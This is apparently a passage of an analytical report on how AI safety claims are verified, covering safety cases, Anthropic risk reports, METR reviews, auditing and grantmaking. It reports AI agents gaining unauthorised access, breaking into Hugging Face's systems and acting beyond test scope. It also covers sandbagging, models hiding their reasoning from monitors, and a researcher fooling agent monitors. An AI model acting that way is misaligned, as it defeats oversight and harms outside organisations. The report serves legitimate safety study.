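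A developer could instead widen the model's powers in stages, for example by letting it read files, then change them, then run other systems unsupervised. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that if it does, it will act on that aim at one of ten levels of power, each equally likely. The chance that it acts at the first level is 1%. If it behaves well through five levels, the chance that it has a hidden aim falls to 5.3%. But the chance that it acts at the sixth level is 1.05%, slightly more than the 1% at the first, and it could now do more damage. If a model with a hidden aim would act on it only at the top level, good behavior through the first nine levels would leave the chance of a hidden aim at 10%.

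This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a model might misjudge its position and act too early. Mythos 5 mistakenly believed that its targets were simulated, which shows that models do misread their situation. A failed early attempt would be very valuable evidence if someone noticed it.

Staged release can also put the most dangerous stage first. For a model with a hidden aim, that stage may be internal use, which comes before any public release. Anthropic's policy identifies AI companies as the most likely place for sabotage in the near term, because models used there could influence how their successors are trained and tested. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held back all models of that class from the public until June, partly because of their skill at getting around cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That delay made sense as a guard against misuse by outsiders.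 In August, Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but holding a model back from the public does not remove the risk from using it internally.

### Releasing the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, run it privately and train away its safeguards. The developer can't see most of what people do with it. If a serious problem appears later, the developer can warn people and stop distributing the model, but nobody can make everyone delete it.

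Any staging therefore has to happen before the weights are published. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months, then publish the weights if nothing serious has gone wrong. This trial would give good evidence about ordinary misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about misuse, since its users could not remove the safeguards. To assess that risk, the developer would have to train the safeguards away itself and test what the altered model could do.

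Another option is to publish smaller models first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four sizes between February and November 2019. OpenAI couldn't undo a release, but it could look for misuse before publishing a larger version. This works only if danger grows gradually with size, because observing how people use a small model that can't help make a weapon provides little evidence about a larger one that can.

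Publishing a model's weights helps verification because outsiders can examine the model directly and keep testing the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Outsiders may find flaws that the developer missed, but by then people who want to exploit those flaws will have copies too.

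## Can a written safety case and outside review take the place of waiting?

Some engineers have to argue that a system is safe long before anyone could see it fail. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so nobody can test an underground repository by filling one and waiting. US regulators set radiation limits covering the next million years for the repository proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

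In such industries, builders write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

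In a safety case for a nuclear waste repository, the main claim might be that nobody living nearby will ever receive more than a set dose of radiation. The argument might be that the metal canisters will last for a very long time and that the surrounding rock will hold back most of what eventually leaks. The evidence includes corrosion experiments, groundwater measurements, and natural sites such as Oklo in Gabon, where uranium ore sustained nuclear reactions about two billion years ago and geologists can measure how far the waste products have moved since. None of this evidence shows the outcome itself, but it lets the builders replace one claim that nobody can check in time with several smaller ones that people can check now, such as how fast the metal corrodes, plus an argument connecting them.

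That argument may contain a mistake, and this possibility can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the chance of a disaster would then be 1%, the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Better measurements would hardly change this figure, but a reviewer who halved the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the risk.

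Safety cases suit aircraft, railways and reactors because engineers design these systems to precise specifications and can list in advance how each part might fail. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model has a further problem, since the supplier may change the model without notice.

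### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They did not try to show that the model had no such aims, which no number of failed searches could prove. They argued that it could not do severe harm even if it had them. The argument has two premises:

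1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how people train, use and oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the need for stealth by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as good at concealment as those people. DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus for the need for situational awareness, and it based the second premise on tests of the model on tasks that stand in for the two abilities.

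The second premise allows for some error, because the model would need both abilities to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has the stealth and the tests missed it, and a 20% chance that it has the situational awareness and the tests missed that. If those errors are independent, there is only a 2% chance that it has both. But a model could hide both abilities at once by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The chance that it has both could then be as high as 10%.

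For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. Some of the gaps they found would be unremarkable in a research paper.

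The reviewers looked for severe harm that people had caused without unusual stealth. In two cases, a single change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

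These examples weaken the first premise but don't quite refute it. Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers treated as severe. Both events were also accidents, so there was no plan for a supervisor to uncover beforehand, as there would be with a scheming model. Still, a model with access to the right system might need to hide its plan only until one change went through.

DeepMind also did not publish a *hazard analysis*, which lists the ways a system could do harm and how bad each would be. Engineers in other safety-critical industries start with this list and derive the safety requirements from it. The reviewers had to make their own. In one of their scenarios, a model weakens the company's safety checks, or staff let the checks decay because they rely on the model too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. An argument about what one model can do by itself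 would not cover this scenario.

DeepMind also left several terms undefined. It did not say how much harm counts as severe, or whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory that people might attach to it. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind also did not say how long the case would hold. Under its general practice, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test do too. Barrett and colleagues saw a more basic problem. The case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind is working to improve many of them. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its own situation. Repository builders, by contrast, have no reason to make their canisters corrode faster. The reviewers wanted DeepMind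 to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They tried to quantify the strength of the evidence, but the results were too subjective to be of much direct use, and many of the tests overlapped.

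Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and its own doubts openly, and thought the gaps were typical of the field. A numbered premise gives outsiders something specific to challenge, which a general assurance does not. But a single round of review took about four person-months, and by the time the review was published in April 2026, Google had released newer models.

### One rating over three reports

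Anthropic has repeatedly published its own assessment of the risk that its models' misalignment contributes to a catastrophe, so one can follow the same claim through time. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, from October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine ways in which sabotage by a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in software or corrupting the data used to train later models. The rating of "very low" rested on three general claims about Opus 4:

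1. It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted copy of the report, other internal documents and interviews with staff. METR agreed with the overall rating. It mainly doubted the second claim, because a model might act on a bad aim without spelling it out in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Reviewing the drafts also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version raised nine minor and three significant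 ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic based its rating of misalignment risk on eight main claims, which no longer included the first of the three, that its models are unreliable on long tasks. The nearest of the eight was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but that is closer to the claim METR had doubted than to the first claim.

In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed, but with more reservations. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so they might have missed more. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

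So the review depended partly on waiting. It also did not cover the unauthorised access that Anthropic discovered in August, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained in January. This happened during a test and not in public use, so METR's statement was still true, and the incident might not have changed the rating. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it in time to take it into account.

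That winter, Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support that rating.

METR also directly tested one safeguard, the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. According to its June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did. That inference holds only while models have to write out their plans where monitors can read them.

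In August 2026, Anthropic changed the rating to "low". It divided the risk into known flaws, unknown flaws that would show up in many situations, and unknown flaws that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = probability of the flaw × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it helps, because nobody can measure its terms. Anthropic mostly uses verbal estimates, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The eight claims also depend on one another. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of them would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. An error in the first claim could therefore make every factor in the formula too low.

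Anthropic judged that the eight claims would still have supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change therefore does not show that the earlier ratings were wrong, since "very low" could have been justified in February even if more uncertainty was justified by August.

Anthropic also disclosed several lapses, including the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters for contractors' chats. Those filters guard against misuse by people, so the gap is not direct evidence about misalignment, but it shows that Anthropic could believe a safeguard was working for most of a year when part of it was not. Other disclosures that thezvi lists include a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading had put pressure on models' written reasoning. That pressure matters for the claim about covert abilities because,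 in OpenAI's experiment with a model that cheated on programming tasks, similar pressure taught the model to stop revealing its plans.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed "low", but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

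METR thus agreed with the rating but doubted how much the methods behind it could detect. The rating also depends on limited capabilities, and Anthropic is working to remove those limits. Barrett and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepMind's case. The rating could be correct in July and out of date by winter even if no one made a mistake. METR's review also came somewhat late, appearing 14 weeks after 15 July, the date of the situation described in Anthropic's report.

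### Test environments that were not isolated

Many safety tests assume, usually without argument, that the test environment is cut off from the outside world. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI found that this assumption had been false. Claude models gained unauthorised access in four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

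Someone could easily have checked the premise by trying to open a web page from inside the test. thezvi cites this lapse against another of Anthropic's claims, that monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model in time. Anthropic did not notice that its tests were connected to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. In Anthropic's defence, the models had been told they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is only limited evidence of how they would act if they knew that their targets were real.

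A different premise, that the model would keep to its task, failed in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so no claim of isolation failed.

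The OpenAI case also exposed a gap in Anthropic's analysis of misalignment. thezvi observes that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm, whereas most of the damage in that case was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. In its August report, Anthropic argues that each of eight specific pathways to catastrophe is unlikely. In thezvi's view, this would be stronger evidence about unforeseen dangers if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight in particular. For the same reason, tests give stronger evidence when developers keep them out of training.

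A conclusion may still be true when one of its premises turns out to be false, but the developer should recheck every other finding that relied on that premise. This requires a record of which findings those are, which a well-made safety case provides.

### How long a finding should last

A *validity period* is how long people may rely on a safety finding before renewing it. Suppose a developer makes two significant changes a month to its models, tools or safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of breaking an assumption behind a finding. The chance that all the assumptions still hold is 0.9², or 81%, after one month, 53% after three months and 28% after six. Anyone who wants to be at least 80% sure that they still hold would have to renew the finding every month.

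Reviews this frequent are hardly possible if each takes four person-months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. Under this system, a finding that assumed an isolated test environment would have lapsed as soon as a monitor detected a connection.

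This works only for assumptions that someone can monitor. Software can detect a new internet connection or a change in a filter's settings. But the assumption that matters most in Anthropic's case is that the model cannot hide its reasoning, and software cannot easily detect when that stops being true. A fixed expiry date is cruder, but it does not depend on anyone noticing the change.

Reviewers can also assess a whole company regularly instead of reviewing each new model, an approach METR considers more promising. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. Company-wide assessments also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, such as the more capable of the two internal models in Anthropic's August report.

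Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much auditors have to take on trust. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

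Readers could use the levels to judge how much to trust a favourable finding. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. If Anthropic had left something out, the reviewers would have had little chance of discovering it. A reader who knows only that outside experts agreed with the rating could easily give their agreement too much weight.

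### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic is therefore giving evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

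According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. These terms are still better for METR than those of the October review, which Anthropic had the right to block altogether but did not.

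Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its examiners away, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR also has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is not independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Some of its funding is also connected to Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which had funding from Coefficient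 Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president and co-wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed.

Gyges does not show that any of this changed a finding, but auditors in other fields have to avoid such ties whether or not anyone can prove an effect. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, which is a kind of dependence even though neither pays the other.

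METR's record is better than you would expect from Gyges's argument. METR agreed with the overall rating in four of the five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports discussed here, and in the fifth it found that the evidence did not support the rating. In one of the four, METR also called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and in another it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms.

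We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a reviewer's independence matters. Suppose a "low" rating has a 10% chance of being wrong. A strict reviewer objects to 80% of wrong ratings and 5% of right ones, while a friendly reviewer objects to 40% of wrong ratings and 1% of right ones.

| Reviewer | Chance that the rating is wrong if the reviewer agrees | Chance that it is wrong if the reviewer objects |
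|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.3% | 64% |
| Friendly | 6.3% | 82% |

*Both start from a 10% chance that the rating is wrong. The figures are invented for illustration.*

A friendly reviewer is less likely to object than a neutral one, so its agreement is weaker evidence and its objections are stronger evidence. Readers who share Gyges's suspicions should therefore discount METR's agreement with the "low" rating but take its criticisms of Anthropic's methods very seriously.

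Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. All companies would engage auditors on standard terms, so none could shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the people who wrote these proposals work for METR and other organisations that might carry out such audits, though stricter rules would also bind those organisations.

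More access does not give a reviewer the power to stop anything. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the developer does not have to listen to them. But a reviewer who can publish may still influence funders, customers and regulators. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

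### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

All of these proposals depend on companies making claims precise enough to audit, and Cotra doubts that they do. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for settled standards, so it is premature to talk about verification. She thinks the field needs much more concrete evidence before it needs anyone to check general statements about risk.

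Outside investigators would then work more like scientists than auditors. They would choose a question that matters for the level of risk, think of several ways to test it and publish as much of the evidence as they could. To check a claim that monitoring is adequate, an auditor might see whether the monitors were switched on, while an investigator would try to get past them, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. The result of such a test is useful even to someone who disagrees with METR about what it implies.

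Cotra expects public evidence to help in several ways. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, so publication is the main way for one company to learn which of another's safety methods work. Scientists outside the industry could contribute, and they have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Seeing the evidence would also help readers tell whether an evaluator was careless or too friendly. This partly answers Gyges's objection, because METR's independence matters less if others can check its reasoning.

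Cotra is involved in METR's work, though she writes that her views are her own. She offers METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of what she wants. METR published its methods and conclusions, but not its code or the exact instructions it gave the AI models it used. She thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of this standard. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A year earlier, in the review of the pilot report, METR had described Anthropic's redactions as relatively small and agreed with them.

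Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists could have helped most with this kind of evidence, but they have to accept METR's reading of it.

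Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise for evidence that must stay confidential. The developer would state publicly that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. A developer could strengthen this by showing the same evidence to two teams that don't know each other's conclusions. If the teams disagreed, outsiders would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing it.

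## How should funders judge research whose value shows only years later?

Reviewers of a safety case can examine a finished model, but funders have to choose among research projects that have not started, some of which concern methods for models that nobody has built yet. Funders will soon face many more of these choices. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of AI safety projects that need money, expects billions of dollars in new donations and too few grantmakers to judge where they should go.

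### What experiments can check

In an essay on whether AI could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts this research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Other work resembles physics or biology, where people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but can test rival interpretations with more experiments and sometimes check the mathematics. People can't use experiments or mathematics to check *conceptual research*, so they think about it, argue and come to a view without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith's examples include working out how AI might become dangerous, planning an overall strategy and writing a safety case.

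Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in philosophy and futurism last much longer than those in the empirical sciences. He still expects the field to need some conceptual research. Such research can also become testable later. Proposals to supervise AI by having models debate each other were conceptual in 2018, and researchers can now test some of the ideas behind them. A funder who rejected everything uncheckable in 2018 would have rejected these proposals.

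One reply to Carlsmith is that his categories are a distraction and only the ease of verification matters. In biology, a few researchers may infer the right answer from indirect hints, and the rest are persuaded as direct evidence accumulates. If direct evidence never accumulates, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the field and hire others who agree. The reply seems right, but funders still need to know what makes work easy to verify, and experiments and formal proof are a large part of that. The reply also gives funders a reason to be wary of expert consensus on conceptual work, since nothing has forced the experts to correct their mistakes.

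Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Funders of conceptual research have to rely more on evaluating the process, for example by checking whether a researcher's earlier arguments held up and whether the researcher admits mistakes.

### Would a common measure of progress help?

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes that researchers who build tools for finding hidden flaws in models all try to raise the same number, the success rate of an AI investigator on a standard set of test models. Marks argues that without such measures, newcomers don't know what to work on and nobody can tell which lines of research deserve more money. Sheshadri and colleagues later built one such test set, the 56 models in *AuditBench*.

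Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Nobody could have predicted which open questions in biology Darwin's theory would answer without more or less having the theory already. Ngo thinks a bad measure is worse than none, because young researchers learn to improve someone else's number instead of trying to understand the problem. Marks agrees about bad measures but thinks this one could be good. He adds that researchers can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

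Ryan Greenblatt's more practical worry is that simply questioning the test models works well because current models are bad at concealing secret aims. He does not expect it to work on the systems that concern him most.

Ngo's argument is a good reason not to allocate a whole budget by one number. But his alternative is to rely on researchers' own judgement, which gives a funder no way to tell a future Darwin from someone who is confused. A funder could pay for measurable work by results and reserve part of the budget for small, early grants to people whose reasoning seems good.

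### What reviews of past grants found

The most systematic public check on grants of this kind covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-run risks. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere looked at grants from two rounds at least two years after the fund made them. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, contacted few people, and compared what he found with what one might have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

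| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

*Sempere's assessment of 23 grants from November 2018 and April 2019.*

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six projects listed under "very little information" succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing but thought might reflect a sensible amount of risk. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better.

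Sempere at first took a lack of information about a grant as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also had no access to the fund's private information. The review covered only projects that received money, so it can't show whether the fund chose better projects than it rejected, or what the grantees would have done without a grant. Sempere kept most individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks.

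Public reviews like this are rare, and confidentiality limits them. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the same fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees asked it not to publish a report on theirs. *Review of past grants* criticises a $100,000 grant from July 2022 to the company Lone Pine Games for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that people can switch off. The grant's main evaluator replied that little seemed to have come of it and that the fund probably wouldn't make it today. One commenter suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation and labelling the riskiest grants in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards which failures to excuse as long shots.

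Newer reviews come mostly from the people who gave the money. Manifund, a funding platform, gives experts budgets to spend on AI safety projects of their choice. Soon after joining Manifund, Richardson (2025) described three successful grants in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, calling his assessments "low-confidence hot takes". One grant gave $143,200 to Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The aim was to find out whether this approach was worth pursuing, and Richardson judges from the group's later papers that it was.

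Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, because giving depends on rare hits. The grants it describes as top hits total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million budgeted for the programme's grants. A few hits can make up for many failures, but a list of them doesn't show that Manifund's experts choose well, because a fund that drew lots among reasonable applicants would have some hits too. Manifund publishes all its grants, so an outsider could review the rest.

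In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, one of those experts reports having been "pretty wrong" about where good opportunities would come from. The expert had expected to find them through a large professional network, but only one of eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations. The expert still felt good about the decisions, partly because peers had deferred to them and most of the projects later received significant funding from others.

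### Delivering a project and reducing risk

None of these reviews measured whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. Sempere rated a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, "more successful than expected". The average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the real test is whether the videos lead people to do research, give money or change society in some other way, which is hard to measure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites a report that over 80% of the alumni of MATS, a research training programme, now work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure shows that MATS supplies the field with workers, but it doesn't measure how much their work reduces risk.

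Suppose a team has an 80% chance of delivering a new safety method. If it delivers, there is a 25% chance that a developer adopts the method, and if one does, a 30% chance that the method prevents serious harm in future models. The overall chance of preventing harm is

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 6%

If a review finds that the team delivered, the chance rises only to 7.5%, but it rises to 30% if the review also finds that a developer adopted the method. Reviewers can therefore learn much more by also checking who uses the work.

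FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, tries to predict adoption before a donor gives. Its *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimates the chance that each project would meet a strict test by the end of 2028, with and without extra donations. To pass, the research organisation Forethought would need two official documents from governments or leading AI developers to cite its new work as a basis for action. The test is hard to pass by accident, but a useful project could easily fail it, because developers rarely name the outside tools they use. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, also by FutureSearch, warns that the company didn't contact the applicants and that each forecast covers only one outcome.

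Other reviewers treat later funding as a sign of success. Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus and divides it by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. On this calculation, Manifund's early grants grew 53-fold and are now "worth" $7.6 million, more than its whole programme had cost. The result depends heavily on the 20% share. Manifund also says roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and a 50% share would give a 133-fold return.

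Later funding is a surrogate endpoint. It shows that another funder was impressed, but that funder cannot yet know whether the research will make future models safer. It also isn't fully independent evidence. The founder of Timaeus, for example, is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in attracting later funders.

### Milestones and prizes

A funder can pay in instalments, releasing each one only when the project reaches a milestone. The video-game grant had no such schedule. A manager of the fund said it would probably use one for a similar grant now, but that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. The manager was also reluctant to demand money back for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as satisfactory progress.

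A good milestone for a method meant for future models is an early result that the method probably wouldn't achieve if it were going to fail later. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on future models. If its team would publish a promising paper 95% of the time when the method will work and 90% of the time when it won't, the paper raises the chance only to 31%. Now suppose the milestone is instead to find planted flaws in a series of increasingly capable models without the success rate falling. If a method that will work passes this test 70% of the time and one that won't passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 60% and a failure lowers it to 14%.

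Many results that are easy to check would make poor milestones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise ways to retrain models, and the best of these significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. That is useful for current models, but a team could probably stop a current model from misbehaving in a particular way without learning much that applies to more powerful ones. The team would therefore be likely to reach the milestone whether or not its method would work on later models.

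A better milestone for an auditing tool would use test models that another team had built in several different ways and kept hidden until the final check. The models should vary because a tool's success can depend on how they learned their flaws, as it did in *AuditBench*. Fabien Roger suggested in reply to Marks that the most valuable test models are those on which existing methods realistically find nothing. Such models would also partly address Greenblatt's worry, since simple questioning would fail on them. But test models take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that an early one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3.

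A funder offering a prize names a result and pays whoever achieves it. The funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed and pays nothing if they all fail. Prizes suit precise targets, so they are of little use for conceptual research. Researchers also have to finance their own attempts, which excludes many unless someone else will risk the money.

### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funding means paying for work after its results are known, in place of or on top of a grant made beforehand. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of success. A funder promises to pay if it succeeds, and an investor covers the $100,000 in return for the right to that payment. An *impact certificate* is a claim of this kind that its owner can sell. The investor needs a price of $500,000 just to break even on average. To earn 10% a year over a three-year wait, the investor needs

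$100,000 × 1.1³ ÷ 0.20 = $665,500

Four times out of five, the investor loses everything.

The funder may still save money. Suppose its staff know the field less well than the investor does, and only 10% of the projects they choose succeed. They would need ten grants, costing $1 million in total, for each success. The funder saves money because the investor judges projects better, which is most plausible when the projects are small and run by people the investor knows.

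The longer the results take, the less the funder saves by paying afterwards. If they took ten years, an investor who wants a 10% annual return would need about $1.3 million. The funder can invest its own money in the meantime, and if that earns 5% a year, paying afterwards remains cheaper for about 15 years. But investors may want far more than 10% for such a risky bet. If they want 30%, paying afterwards is cheaper for only a little over three years, which is too short for most claims about future models.

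Funders with different time horizons could buy the certificate in turn, so that none has to wait for the whole period. The first might pay $665,500 after three years, once other researchers are using the method. A second could promise to buy the certificate from the first four years later if the method still works on much more capable models. If there is a 50% chance of that, a first buyer who wants an expected return of 10% a year would need the second to pay about $1.95 million. A charitable first buyer could accept less.

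Each buyer except the last is partly guessing what the next one will pay, as traders do in a long-running prediction market. The last buyer still has to work out which research helped. Some proposals call for payouts if humanity survives the arrival of very advanced AI, but survival alone wouldn't show which of a thousand papers had helped.

### Harmful gambles

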